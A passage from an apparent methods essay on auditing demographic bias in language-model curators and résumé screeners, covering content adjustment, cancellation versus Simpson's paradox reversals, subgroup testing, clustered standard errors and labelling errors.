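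If authors aged 65 and over wrote 18% of the posts, matching their share of the panel, a rate of 11.5% would give them a representation gap of about +3 points. Their measured gap averaged +3.5 points across all six wordings. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the preference for news varied with the wording, but topic could plausibly account for much of the age gap.

Other groups also gained or lost when the models saw only text. Authors aged 25–34 lost 2.7 points. Left-leaning authors gained 3.8 points and right-leaning authors 2.6, while centrists lost 4.9 and centre-right authors 2.4. Black authors lost between 1.6 and 2.7 points, depending on the model.

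### What adjusting for content changed

Pagan and colleagues tested how much of these differences content could account for by running their within-list regression twice on the text-only results, first with demographic attributes alone and then with topic, length, sentiment and other content features added. Without the content features, there were 78 statistically significant associations between a demographic category and selection by one of the models. Adding the features shrank the median coefficient by 32.8%. Of the 78, 25 lost significance and three changed sign.

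Attenuation was therefore common and reversal rare. The paper identifies two of the three reversals, both for authors aged 55–64, one with Claude and one with Gemini. It doesn't identify the third, although a file of coefficients accompanies the audit. Pagan and colleagues describe the association for the 55–64 group as weak and say it mostly lost significance after adjustment, so the new direction may be noise. A sign change in a regression also isn't enough to show Simpson's paradox proper, because one group may still have led in some topics and trailed in others.

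Adjustment affected some associations more than others. Authors aged 65 and over remained over-represented with all three models, and those aged 25–34 remained under-represented. Gender differences shrank but persisted with all three. The under-representation of black authors was significant with every model before adjustment but only with Claude afterwards. Asian authors' over-representation barely changed, but the panel included only 17 Asian authors. The advantage of authors without a high-school education, who made up 1.2% of the panel, disappeared with Claude and Gemini.

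The median reduction of a third covers all the measured content features together, and Pagan and colleagues call the analysis descriptive, not a causal test of mediation. The figure therefore doesn't show how much of the demographic inequality topic causes. It may also understate the role of content, because adding features that strongly predict selection to this type of regression tends to push the other coefficients away from zero, even if the groups write the same kinds of posts. Pooling can shrink an odds ratio for the same reason.

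The 78 associations also exclude any that became significant only after adjustment. Suppose a group writes about topics that the models favour, but in a style that they rank lower. The two effects could cancel in the first regression, and the disadvantage would appear only in the second, which holds topic fixed. An audit meant to detect cancellation should report these cases alongside the 78.

Also adjusting for likes and followers shrank the associations that were still significant by a median of only 1.1%, and none changed sign or lost significance. This is reassuring for this data set, but it doesn't show that adjusting for likes is safe in general.

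### Right-leaning authors

The audit's text is inconsistent about right-leaning authors. It reports that they were over-represented by 2.6 points, but later refers to the models' "aversion to right-leaning authors" and attributes much of this aversion to content.

The other results support over-representation. Right-leaning authors were close to parity when the prompt asked for popular or engaging posts, and gained between 5.3 and 6.9 points when it asked for informative or controversial ones. The regression could in principle show the opposite, because it may hold party affiliation fixed while estimating the effect of ideology, and the two overlap heavily. But Pagan and colleagues also calculated selection probabilities from the regression without content features. They describe the result as U-shaped, with the political centre below both ends, so "aversion" looks like a mistake.

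If so, the finding is that content explains much of a group's advantage in selection. Right-leaning authors' association with selection was significant for Claude and Gemini before adjustment, but for no model afterwards. Left-leaning authors' advantage remained significant for all three. The right's extra visibility seems to come largely from the topics and style that the audit measured, but part of the left's seems to come from something the audit didn't measure.

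### Telling the models more about the author

The remaining associations could mean that a model works out who wrote a post and favours certain people. Pagan and colleagues tested whether the models could infer an author's identity from one post. Claude guessed race correctly 79% of the time, the same as always guessing "white" for this panel, and identified only 17% of black authors correctly. It did somewhat better than always guessing the largest group on gender (69% against 54%) and ideology (35% against 31%). GPT-4o Mini and Gemini mostly refused to guess. This is limited evidence, since a model could respond to signs of identity without being able or willing to name them.

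The five levels of context give a more direct test, because only the added information differed between levels and must therefore account for any systematic change. Adding the survey answers to the text and platform figures changed most groups' gaps very little. The models had no strong general response to an explicit label, at least when they already had the other information.

Likes and other platform figures mattered more and usually widened existing gaps. To compare the sources, Pagan and colleagues added up the size of the changes at each stage. Under the controversial wording, text accounted for 72% of the total and platform figures for 15%. Under the engaging wording, the shares were 29% and 58%. A gap within topics under the engaging wording may therefore reflect earlier popularity much more than the writing.

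### Separate paths in résumé screening

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, go further than the November audit by estimating how a person's group affects a model's decision through each separate route. They built 60,884 artificial résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics to keep realistic relationships among age, gender, race, education and place. Language models, including some that read images of the résumés, scored each applicant from 0 to 100.

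The analysis divides the total effect of gender or race into three parts:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Qualifications here are education and work experience, while proxies are names and addresses, which can reveal an applicant's group but have little to do with the job. To estimate the effect of gender through qualifications, Yu and colleagues hold names and addresses fixed and compare the expected scores for education and experience typical of men with the scores for education and experience typical of women. The difference can depend on whether the names and addresses are typical of women or of men, so Yu and colleagues average the two estimates, much as Kitagawa's formula splits the interaction equally.

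Yu and colleagues examined 120 combinations of occupation, résumé format, group attribute and model. In six, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and left no significant total effect, so an auditor who measured only the overall gap would have missed both. In another six, the only significant effect was through qualifications, and in six more it was through proxies. Both indirect routes were significant in 53. The study treated an effect as absent if its 95% confidence interval included zero, so some of these effects may be real but small.

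The most common finding is harder to interpret. A significant "direct" effect remained in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race or include a photo. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models inferred the attribute from other details and used it. But those details, such as names, are also what the analysis is meant to hold fixed. The effect may remain because the analysis grouped some detailed variables into broader categories, which could leave out information that a model could still read. The apparent direct effect may then be an indirect one that the measurements missed. The same applies to the November audit, because when a curator sees only text, any effect that remains after adjusting for content must still come from the text.

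Yu and colleagues sort the routes into fair and unfair by analogy with US employment law, which allows an employer to defend a gap by showing that it results from job-related requirements. They caution that deciding which routes are fair is a normative question, and that the answer for the same variables might differ in another country or occupation. Whether topic counts as a qualification or a proxy in a ranking audit therefore remains open.

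### Is a preference for news a legitimate aim?

People who treat topic like a qualification can point out that every editor prefers some subjects to others. A curator with ten places can't give every topic an equal chance and still serve a purpose. If an operator asks for informative posts, news is a reasonable choice, and older authors will gain because they write more of it. If this is bias, almost any editorial policy is biased, since few topics are equally popular with every group of authors.

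Pagan and colleagues are less willing to accept the preference for news as given, though they do not claim it is wrong. They argue that the models apply their own hierarchy of content, and that an instruction such as "informative" becomes a rule for distributing attention once a platform uses it at scale. On this view, a platform has to justify that hierarchy as well as how it treats authors within each topic.

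The neutral prompt "Rank these posts" gives no purpose, but in the April audit it nearly doubled the share of news, while asking for popular posts reduced it. In November, topic accounted for 11.4% of the variation in selection when the model was asked for controversial posts and 1.0% when it was asked for popular ones. An operator who used the neutral prompt would get a strong preference for news without having chosen it, and could hardly defend that preference as an editorial aim.

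A stated purpose doesn't settle whether selecting by topic is fair either. In *Griggs*, the employer had a legitimate interest in capable workers, but the diploma requirement had little to do with finding them. Similarly, a curator asked for informative posts might pick a repetitive comment on the day's headlines over a diary post about living with a rare disease. If it does so because it treats news as a proxy for informativeness, the operator's purpose doesn't justify the resulting gap.

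To help test whether the preference for news serves its purpose, researchers could give people the same lists and instructions as the models, hide the authors' names, and compare how much news each group picks. If people who were asked for informative posts chose about as much news as the models did, that would strengthen the case for treating topic as a qualification. The sample would need readers of different ages and political views, because a panel of older readers might share older authors' interests. Past likes would be a poor substitute, since they also reflect who already had an audience.

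Researchers could test whether topic is the route for bias by asking authors from each group to write posts on randomly assigned topics, which would break the link between group and topic. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest the topic mix had caused it. If it remained, the cause would have to be something else in the writing. Having a language model rewrite existing posts on new topics would be cheaper, but it might also remove the differences in style that the test needs. To test whether the ranking model responds to identity itself, researchers could keep each post the same and change its author's stated age or party. The November audit disclosed only the true answers.

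An operator could not decide from either result how much inequality to accept. If readers of every age wanted as much news as the models picked, this preference for news would serve them well, but young authors would still reach fewer people. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the platform owes to its authors as well as to its readers.

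## The case for reporting subgroups separately

Pooled and standardised rates are both averages, and the difference between two groups' averages can be zero even when a curator treats the groups very differently. Suppose women and men each wrote 1,000 posts about news and 1,000 about sport.

| Topic | Women: shown | Women: picked | Men: shown | Men: picked | Women's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
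| News | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 1,000 | 90 (9%) | +4 points |
| Sport | 1,000 | 70 (7%) | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | −4 points |
| Both topics | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 0 |

The pooled rates are equal for women and men, and so are the rates standardised with equal weights for the two topics. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1. An auditor who relied on any of these measures would conclude that the curator treats women and men alike, though it favours women's posts about news and men's posts about sport.

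This is a cancellation. Unlike in a reversal, one group leads on some topics and the other leads on others, so comparing the groups within each topic gives no single answer. Standardising can't help, because the two groups already have the same mix of topics, and other weights would only change which group appears to lead.

*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review of methods for studying effects that vary, points out that every summary keeps some of the differences between effects and averages out the rest. The case for separate reporting is that an auditor should look at the differences before choosing which ones to average out.

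When opposite effects in two strata cancel in the average, how much this matters depends partly on whether the same people experience both. If a curator favors women's news posts but disfavors their sport posts, a woman who posts equally about both gains about as much as she loses, while a woman who posts only about sport just loses. An average is most misleading when the strata contain different people or are different systems.

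An average across different systems, such as employers, can hide gaps within each one. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by an average of 2.1 percentage points, while the average gap between men and women was not significant. Yet the gender gap varied more between companies than the racial gap did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points against 1.9. If the gender gaps followed a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of the companies would have favoured men or women by more than 2.7 points.

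### Simulated readers on X

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreements on social media. The study audited X's recommendation algorithm in November 2024, about a year before Musk announced the move to Grok. It used a language model to simulate readers, not to curate content, and compared groups of those readers.

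The researchers wrote 14 personas, eight left-leaning and six right-leaning. Each combined an age, gender, race, education and home city with one of the political types that the Pew Research Center uses to classify Americans. OpenAI's GPT-4o received the persona's description and each post that X showed, then chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in total, but only 826 passed X's verification. Over 24 days, starting on US presidential election day, X showed posts to the accounts more than 200,000 times.

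Each account spent half its sessions in the For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and half in the Following feed, which shows the newest posts first. Amplification is the percentage change from the newest-first feed to the ranked one, as in the earlier Twitter audit by Huszár and colleagues, but here the change is in how common each type of post was.

| Type of post | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
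|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% (n.s.) |
| High-reach | +3.4% (n.s.) | −11.0% | +38.4% |
| Left-leaning | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |
| Right-leaning | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Political | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Polarising | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Here "n.s." means not statistically significant, and high-reach posts are those whose authors had more followers than the sample median.

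Only the high-reach row shows a clear cancellation, with significant effects in opposite directions. In the toxic row, the overall figure of +39.2% averages a large effect in one group with an effect in the other that was not significantly different from zero, so it describes neither group. For right-leaning posts, the overall figure describes both groups well.

The published figures also allow a rough reconstruction of the high-reach result. High-reach posts made up 64.5% of the Following feed on average. The overall amplification of +3.4% is a weighted average of the two groups' figures, so left-leaning accounts must carry about 71% of the weight. If eight-fourteenths of the accounts were left-leaning, high-reach posts made up about 80% of their Following feed and 44% of the right-leaning accounts' feed. The corresponding shares in For You would be about 71% and 61%. The algorithm seems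 to have moved both groups towards a similar mix by showing left-leaning accounts fewer popular authors and right-leaning accounts more.

The +3.4% also depends on the researchers' choice of personas. With six left-leaning and eight right-leaning personas, the same behaviour by X would have produced about +10%.

These differences do not show that X responded to political leaning itself. GPT-4o chose the accounts each persona followed at the start, and it may have reacted to posts differently when playing a conservative. All six right-leaning personas were white, while half of the left-leaning ones were not. With so few personas on each side, the margins of error may also be too narrow.

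### Changing one detail of a profile

Morosini and colleagues avoided these problems by running an experiment within each persona. Some accounts kept the persona's original profile, while others gave X a different location, birth date or gendered name. GPT-4o received the same persona description for all of them, so a systematic difference between the accounts should come from X's response to the profile.

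In this experiment, "lift" is the rate of a type of post in For You minus its rate in Following. Three profile details and six types of post give 18 effects, each averaged across the personas. Two had p-values below 0.05. An older age raised the lift of toxic posts by 0.8 percentage points (p = 0.031), and a more urban location lowered the lift of polarising posts by 1.6 points (p = 0.024).

In 18 tests, about one result like this would occur by chance even if X did not use profiles. Morosini and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the results declared significant. It orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/18 (0.0028), the second with 0.05 × 2/18 (0.0056), and so on. None of the 18 effects remained significant after the correction.

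They then estimated the effects separately for each persona, giving 14 × 3 = 42 effects for each type of post. For each type, a joint F-test checked the hypothesis that all 42 true effects were zero. The tests rejected that hypothesis for all six types, with p-values from 0.022 for polarising posts to below 0.001 for four of the others, and all six results remained significant after correction.

Morosini and colleagues conclude that X's response varied between personas and cancelled out in the average. This is plausible, but their tests don't quite establish it, because the null hypothesis was that all the effects were zero, not that they were all equal. The tests could also reject that hypothesis if X responded to a changed profile in the same small way for every persona. The weak pooled results count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

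Estimates with opposite signs don't show that the effect differs between personas either. To change the gender signal, the researchers gave a woman's name to eight male personas and a man's name to six female ones. If X showed more political posts to every account with a male name, the estimates would be negative for the first eight personas and positive for the other six, even if a male name had the same effect on all of them. The pooled analysis accounts for the direction of each change, but the persona-level estimates compare each changed profile only with its own original. A better test would express all the changes in the same direction and then check whether the effects are equal.

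Of the 252 separate estimates (42 for each of six types of post), 26 were significant at the 5% level. If there were no effects, about 13 would be significant by chance, so perhaps half of the 26 are false positives, but we can't tell which from the count. Morosini and colleagues call the persona-level analysis exploratory, caution against interpreting any single estimate in isolation, and base their conclusions on the joint tests.

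One persona serves as an unplanned control. Its original and "new" locations were both in California, and the researchers assigned internet addresses by state, so the location visible to X did not change. Any apparent effect of location for that persona would have to be noise.

### Testing for opposite effects

In 1985 the biostatisticians Gail and Simon developed a test for whether effects really go in opposite directions across subgroups, which is the question that matters most here. They distinguished these effects from ones that vary only in size because a doctor can usually give every patient a treatment that helps some more than others, but not one that helps some and harms others. The distinction is also useful in a ranking audit. If women led by six points in news and one point in sport, the average would show the right direction for both topics but the wrong size.

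To apply the test, an auditor divides each stratum's gap by its standard error and squares the result. The squares for strata where women lead add up to Q⁺, and those for strata where men lead add up to Q⁻. The test statistic is the smaller sum:

Q = min(Q⁺, Q⁻)

If the true gaps all favour the same group, one of the sums should be small. A large Q therefore means there is strong evidence of gaps in both directions. With two strata, Q must exceed 2.71 to be significant at the 5% level.

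In the news and sport example, the standard errors are about 1.40 and 1.28 points. Q⁺ is (4 ÷ 1.40)², or 8.2, and Q⁻ is (4 ÷ 1.28)², or 9.8. Q is the smaller of the two, 8.2, with a p-value of about 0.002, so the opposite gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Common statistics packages already include the test. The SAS manual page *The FREQ Procedure* describes a version for differences between rates in stratified tables, and selection counts take this form. The simple standard errors above treat posts as independent, but posts in the same list compete for ten places. An auditor could get better standard errors by repeatedly resampling whole lists.

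Another advantage of direction over size is that it doesn't depend on the measure. A group that leads on the difference between selection rates also leads on their ratio and on the odds ratio. But if a group's selection rate is 4% against 2% in one topic and 22% against 20% in another, its lead is two percentage points in both, while the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.1 in the second. An auditor could say that the effect varies by topic or that it doesn't, depending on the measure.

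### Averages over models and prompts

The gender results of the two LLM-curator audits show how averaging over models can hide a gap. In the April audit, Pagan and colleagues found that women's share of Claude's picks was about 4 percentage points below their share of the pool, while for GPT-4o Mini and Gemini it was one or two points above. The three-model average is therefore between −0.7 points and zero, which looks like near-equality. But Claude's selection rate was about 9.0% for women and 10.4% for men.

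The direction also depended on the prompt. Women lost 3.3 points on average when the prompt asked for posts of general interest, but gained 1.1 when it asked for controversial ones. When it asked for informative posts, men lost 4.5 points and women a little over one, while authors whose gender was unknown gained. Women's selection rate was therefore below the overall 10% but above men's. An auditor who reported only that women were under-represented would miss the larger shortfall among men. Pagan and colleagues inferred gender from profiles and posts, and they treat these results as exploratory.

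The November audit used self-reported gender, and the gaps were larger. The table shows the male skew when the models saw only text. Male skew is how much larger men's share was among the posts the models selected than among the posts they passed over.

| Prompt asks for | Average of three models | GPT-4o Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Popular posts | −0.8 points | −6.6 points |
| Engaging posts | +0.8 points | −7.0 points |
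| Controversial posts | +11.5 points | +7.3 points |

Under the popular and engaging wordings, the average suggests almost no difference between men and women, but GPT-4o Mini clearly favoured women. If men wrote 45.9% of the posts, matching their share of the panel, a skew of −7.0 points implies selection rates of about 11.2% for women and 8.6% for men.

Pagan and colleagues report that Claude and Gemini favoured men under every wording, by between 2.9 and 14.2 points. The figures for popular posts are slightly inconsistent with that range. If the three models averaged −0.8 and GPT-4o Mini was at −6.6, the other two must have averaged +2.1, which is below the reported minimum. The discrepancy is too small to change the conclusion that the models disagreed.

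Reporting each model separately would not be enough, because the direction of GPT-4o Mini's skew also depended on the wording. It favoured women under the popular and engaging wordings and men under the informative and controversial ones, where the skews were +1.7 and +7.3 points. The average across all four wordings is −1.2 points, which would suggest only a mild preference for women. The gaps are fully visible only in a table with a separate entry for each model and wording.

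Averaging over the amount of background information can also hide changes. Republican authors were over-represented by 1.3 points when the models saw only text, but under-represented by 2.5 points when the models also saw platform figures and survey answers.

The two audits gave similar results for two of the three models. In both, Claude favoured men and GPT-4o Mini generally favoured women. Gemini slightly favoured women in April but favoured men in November. The April audit used Gemini 2.0 Flash and the November audit used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the posts and gender labels also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new model.

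Opposite effects cancel out in averages for content as well as for authors. In the April audit, the posts that the models picked were on average only 0.002 more toxic than the pool, on a scale from 0 to 1. That average combines an increase of 0.095 under the engaging wording with a decrease of 0.087 under the informative one. The pools averaged about 0.13, so the engaging wording raised toxicity by roughly 70% and the informative wording cut it by about two-thirds.

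An average over models or prompts may also describe no system anyone would use. A platform that adopts GPT-4o Mini and asks for engaging posts gets that combination's skew of −7.0 points, and Claude's opposite preference does not offset it. The average would be relevant to a platform that assigned users to the three models at random. It can also help a researcher who wants to know whether wordings have similar effects across models. But the three models are not a random sample of all LLMs, so even a precise average over them is a weak guide to a fourth model.

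### A cancellation described as Simpson's paradox

Even careful researchers can overlook the difference between cancellation and reversal. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them on questions about other characteristics. Half of the questions gave enough context to identify the right person, and for the other half the correct answer was that nobody could know.

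After training, the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on questions about physical appearance rose by 3.0 points overall. It rose by 20.3 points when the context gave the answer and fell by 14.3 points when it didn't. The training apparently made the model more likely to pick someone, whether or not the context supported the choice.

Paraschou and colleagues link their findings to Simpson's paradox, but the effects for the two question types cancelled out when combined. A reversal was practically impossible because each type made up half of the questions before and after training.

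### The risk of false findings

Separate reporting makes chance findings more likely, as Wachter and colleagues warn. The November audit has 44 demographic categories and 90 combinations of settings, which gives 3,960 possible gaps. Even if none of the curators favoured any group, about 200 of those gaps would be significant at the 5% level. A critic of a platform could publish the worst of them, and the platform could respond with a few in the opposite direction.

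This is a strong argument against searching every possible subgroup, but a weaker one against splitting results by model and prompt. An operator has to choose a model and a prompt, so those strata correspond to real decisions and the auditor knows them before seeing any results. A joint test can also show whether there is anything to explain before anyone looks at individual gaps, as long as its null hypothesis matches the claim.

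Another common error is to conclude that an effect differs between subgroups because it is significant in one and not in the other. The second estimate may simply be less precise. Auditors can avoid this error by testing the difference directly, as Morosini and colleagues did. The 84.3-point difference between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts in the amplification of toxic posts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. For political posts, the difference between +18.1% and +8.7% was significant only before correction, and for polarising posts the difference was never significant. Their data therefore support separate figures for the two groups on some types of post but not all.

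Detecting a difference between the gaps in two equally sized subgroups takes roughly four times as many posts as detecting an overall gap of the same size, because the difference has about twice the standard error of the overall gap. An audit just large enough to detect an overall gap will therefore often miss an equally large difference between subgroups. In such an audit, a non-significant test for that difference is poor evidence that the average applies to everyone.

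## How to tell a real reversal from noise, bad labels or a chosen grouping

In the news-and-diaries example, L leads R within both topics but trails overall. These gaps are exact for the 1,000 posts the curator picked. But an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about the curator, not just these picks, has to ask whether another batch would show the same pattern.

### Sampling error in the example

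If a curator picks a fraction p of one group's n posts and a fraction q of the other group's m posts, the standard error of the gap is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

The standard error of the difference between two rates is the typical size of the error due to chance. For news it is √(0.18 × 0.82/4,000 + 0.20 × 0.80/1,000) = 0.014, or 1.4 points.

| | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
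|---|---|---|---|
| News | L leads by 2.0 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Diaries | L leads by 0.75 | 0.38 | 2.0 |
| Both topics | R leads by 9.2 | 0.59 | 15.5 |

Auditors usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. R's pooled lead far exceeds that. L's lead in diaries barely reaches it (p = 0.047), and its lead in news falls short (p = 0.15). A reversal requires L to lead in both topics, so the evidence for it is no stronger than the evidence for the news gap. L's standardised lead of 1.4 points also falls slightly short, at 1.9 standard errors.

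Chance can easily produce a table like this one. If the curator treats the two groups identically within each topic, R still leads by about ten points overall because R writes mostly about news. Within each topic, L leads about half the time by chance, so L leads in both topics, a full reversal, in about one audit in four.

With 18 topics, as in the November audit, chance alone would put L ahead in all of them in only about one in 262,000 audits. But requiring L to lead in every topic would often miss a real reversal. If L's true lead in every topic were 1.4 standard errors, L would lead in all 18 in fewer than a quarter of audits. When there are many small topics, the standardised gap and its standard error are more informative than a count of the topics in which L leads.

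Even in a well-known medical example of Simpson's paradox, chance could account for each of the gaps. Nehmiz (2016), in *A Bayes view on Simpson's paradox*, gives the figures for two kinds of kidney stone surgery, each with 350 patients. Open surgery succeeded more often than the percutaneous method (through a small puncture) for both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large stones (73.0% against 68.8%), but less often overall (78.0% against 82.6%). These gaps are 1.9, 0.7 and 1.5 standard errors respectively.

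There is no sampling error when the data cover everything the claim is about. Linusson and Stamps (2018), in *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2×2×2 Contingency Tables*, use the example of the US House of Representatives vote on the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Democrats voted for it at a higher rate than Republicans in the North (95% against 85%) and in the South (9% against 0%), but at a lower rate overall (63% against 80%). The reversal is a fact about that vote, although a single changed vote could have removed it. The South had only 11 Republicans, and if one of them had voted yes, their rate would have been 9.1%, above the Democrats' 8.8%. An auditor can likewise report a reversal in one set of picks without claiming that the curator would repeat it.

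### Repeated authors and repeated lists

The formula for the standard error assumes that each post gives separate information. But one author's posts tend to resemble one another, so a curator that likes one of them will probably like others. If each author wrote m posts, and the outcomes of two posts by the same author have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's selection rate is larger by a factor of

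1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose each R author wrote eight news posts and two diaries, each L author wrote two news posts and eight diaries, and ρ is 0.1. The variance of R's news rate is then 1.7 times what the simple formula gives. L's leads fall to 1.3 standard errors in news and 1.8 in diaries, so neither lead is significant.

The April audit inferred demographics for only 279 authors. If they wrote all 5,000 posts in the pool, they averaged about 18 each. Every published pool share for gender, politics and minority status corresponds to a whole number of these authors, including 50 left-leaning, 121 right-leaning and 102 of unknown leaning, so the figures appear to be shares of authors rather than posts. The two would differ if some authors posted more than others, so the selection rates calculated from these shares, 15.0% for left-leaning authors and 9.0% for right-leaning ones, are approximate.

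A rough calculation suggests that noise could explain Claude's gender difference in the April findings, but probably not the political difference. The audit does not report how much selection rates varied between authors. If the standard deviation was 10 points, the six-point difference between left-leaning and right-leaning authors would be about 3.6 standard errors, while Claude's difference of about 1.4 points between men and women would be only 1.1 standard errors.

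The April lists also recur across conditions, because Pagan and colleagues set each trial's random seed from its number alone. Every model and wording should therefore have received the same 100 lists. The 1,800 Twitter/X lists would then contain only about 4,300 different posts from a pool of 5,000. The audit found a significant political gap in 16 of the 18 Twitter/X conditions, using tests that count each post separately. These 16 results are not independent, because the conditions share post authors and lists.

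Pagan and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem in November with a regression that compares posts within each list. This accounts for competition for the ten places, but not for repeated authors or posts. For each model, the text-only regression covers 600 choices, because each of the 100 lists appears with the same posts under six wordings. If a model picked the same posts whatever the wording, the correct standard errors would be about 2.4 (the square root of six) times the reported ones. The wordings did change the picks, so the true factor is smaller, but some of the 78 significant associations might not remain significant after the correction.

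Resampling by author can account for the repetition. An auditor draws authors at random from the original set until there are as many as before, allowing the same author to come up more than once. Each time an author is drawn, all their posts and the curator's decisions on them go into the new sample. The auditor recalculates the pooled gap and the gap in each topic, then repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of each gap across the repeats is its standard error.

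Resampling by list works the same way, except that the auditor draws whole lists. The results for every model and wording tested on a list must stay with that list, or the auditor will again count the same posts as new evidence. The November lists are consecutive, so a news story can run through several of them, and drawing blocks of neighbouring lists would be safer.

Authors appear in many lists and lists contain many authors, so resampling only authors or only lists misses one kind of repetition. An auditor can add the variances from these two methods and subtract the variance from resampling author–list pairs, or more simply report the larger of the two standard errors. Asking the model to rank the same lists again reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from having only 50 left-leaning authors.

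### Errors and gaps in the labels

Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning authors wrote 1,000 posts per group, and the curator picks 14% of the left's posts and 6% of the right's. If the auditor mislabels 20% of each group's posts at random, the measured rates are 12.4% and 7.6%, and the gap falls from 8 percentage points to 4.8. Errors may be more common for diary writers, because diaries reveal less about politics, and the gap would then shrink more in diaries than in news.

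Missing author labels can create a gap in selection rates where there is none. Suppose left-wing and right-wing authors each wrote 500 political posts and 500 others, and the curator picks 18% of the political posts and 2% of the others, whoever wrote them. Both sides have a selection rate of 10%. The labelling method identifies the author's side for 90% of each side's political posts. For the other posts, it does so for 80% of the right's, perhaps from slogans in the authors' profiles, but only 20% of the left's. Among the labelled posts, the selection rate is therefore about 15% for the left and 10% for the right.

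| Label | Shown | Picked |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 550 | 83 (15.1%) |
| Right | 850 | 89 (10.5%) |
| Unknown | 600 | 28 (4.7%) |

The left now seems to have a 4.6-point advantage. The method kept most of the left's non-political posts in the unknown group, so their low selection rate no longer lowers the left's overall rate.

In the April audit, Pagan and colleagues used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral v0.2, to label each author from their profile and up to 20 posts, with more posts in later rounds if needed. They accepted a label only if both models gave the same one, which reduces wrong labels but left the political leaning of 36.6% of the pool unknown.

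Those unknown authors probably don't overturn the April result. Suppose half of them were left-leaning and half right-leaning. To cancel the left's overall lead, the curators would have had to pick about 12.2% of posts by the unlabelled right-leaning authors and 5.0% of posts by the unlabelled left-leaning ones. That would be a strong preference for the right, the opposite of their preference among labelled authors.

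A harder problem is circularity, because the same posts can affect both an author's label and their ranking. An author who often writes about abortion rights is easy to label as left-leaning, and a curator that ranks political argument highly will tend to pick those posts. An equally left-wing author who writes about gardening may get neither a label nor a place in the top ten. The measured gap then shows a preference for recognisably left-wing writing, not for left-wing people.

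Leaving political posts out of the labelling would not fully solve this. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two language models reliably identified people's politics from Debate.org and Reddit posts, even in discussions that were not explicitly political. An auditor could label authors from one half of their posts and have the curator rank the other half. The same post then couldn't determine both the label and the pick, though the author's usual style and subjects would still connect them.

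### Why the two audits disagree about right-leaning authors

The April audit found that right-leaning authors lost visibility, while the November audit, which used survey answers, found that they gained it. The table multiplies the November gaps by 0.9 to put both audits on the April measure. The centre-left figure is calculated from the others, since the gaps must add up to zero.

| Leaning | April, inferred | November, self-reported |
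|---|---|---|
| Left | +9.0 | +3.4 |
| Centre-left | too few authors | +0.8 |
| Centre | none | −4.4 |
| Centre-right | too few authors | −2.2 |
| Right | −4.2 | +2.3 |
| Unknown | −5.0 | none |

The conflict is larger for some prompt wordings. When the prompt asked for informative posts, right-leaning authors lost 12.4 points in April but gained at least 4.8 points in November on the same measure.

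Labels could explain part of this. The April labelling models could answer "center", but no author got that label, and only six were labelled centre-left or centre-right. Many moderates probably became unknown, which would fit the similar losses of the April unknowns and the November centrists. Others may have become "right". Merging the right and centre-right in November would give a combined gap of only +0.2 points. Adding the centrists would bring it to −4.2, the same as the April figure. That match is a coincidence, but changing the categories can reverse the sign without any change in the picks.

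Labels still can't account for the whole conflict, because the posts changed too. Right-leaning authors were 43.4% of the April pool but only 10.4% of the November panel, so they faced different competition. None of the April posts mentioned another user, while 54.4% of the November posts did, and the models tended to avoid such posts. Links appeared in 14.5% of posts in April and 55.6% in November. The lists were random in April and chronological in November.

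The newer version of Gemini is unlikely to be the main reason. It is one of three models, so its gap would have had to change by nearly 20 points to move the average from −4.2 to +2.3 by itself.

The direct test would apply the April labelling method to the November authors and recalculate the gaps from the same picks. Any change would be due to the labels. The linked posts and survey answers are not public, so the test would have to be done by someone with access, such as Pagan and colleagues.

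### How often reversals arise by chance

An auditor who tries enough ways of dividing the posts will eventually find a reversal. The simplest case has two groups, two outcomes and two strata, which makes a table of eight cells. Nehmiz reports a proof by Pavlides and Perlman that if every possible set of eight proportions is equally likely, the probability that a table contains a reversal is exactly 1 in 60.

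The November data include six yes-or-no features of each post, such as whether it contains a link or is a reply. An auditor who split the comparison between men and women by each feature, in all 90 combinations of settings, would get 540 tables. If these behaved like random tables, about nine would contain a reversal. These reversals would not be independent, because every combination uses the same posts.

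*The Asymptotic Proportion of Subdivisions of a 2×2 Table* (Hadjicostas, 1998) covers a case closer to that of an auditor who has found a pooled gap, because it treats the overall table as fixed. In a large sample, at most one in 12 of the possible ways to split that table in two produces a reversal. But an auditor who can choose how to merge categories has many chances to find one, since 18 topics can be combined into two groups in 131,071 ways.

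Reversals were much rarer in a search of real survey data. *In Search Of* (Downey, 2021) tested 84,118 combinations of questions and groupings from the US General Social Survey and found 19 reversals, many of them noise. In one of the more convincing cases, people who prayed more were less likely to support a gun law among both men and women, but more likely to support it overall, because women prayed more than men and were more likely to support the law.

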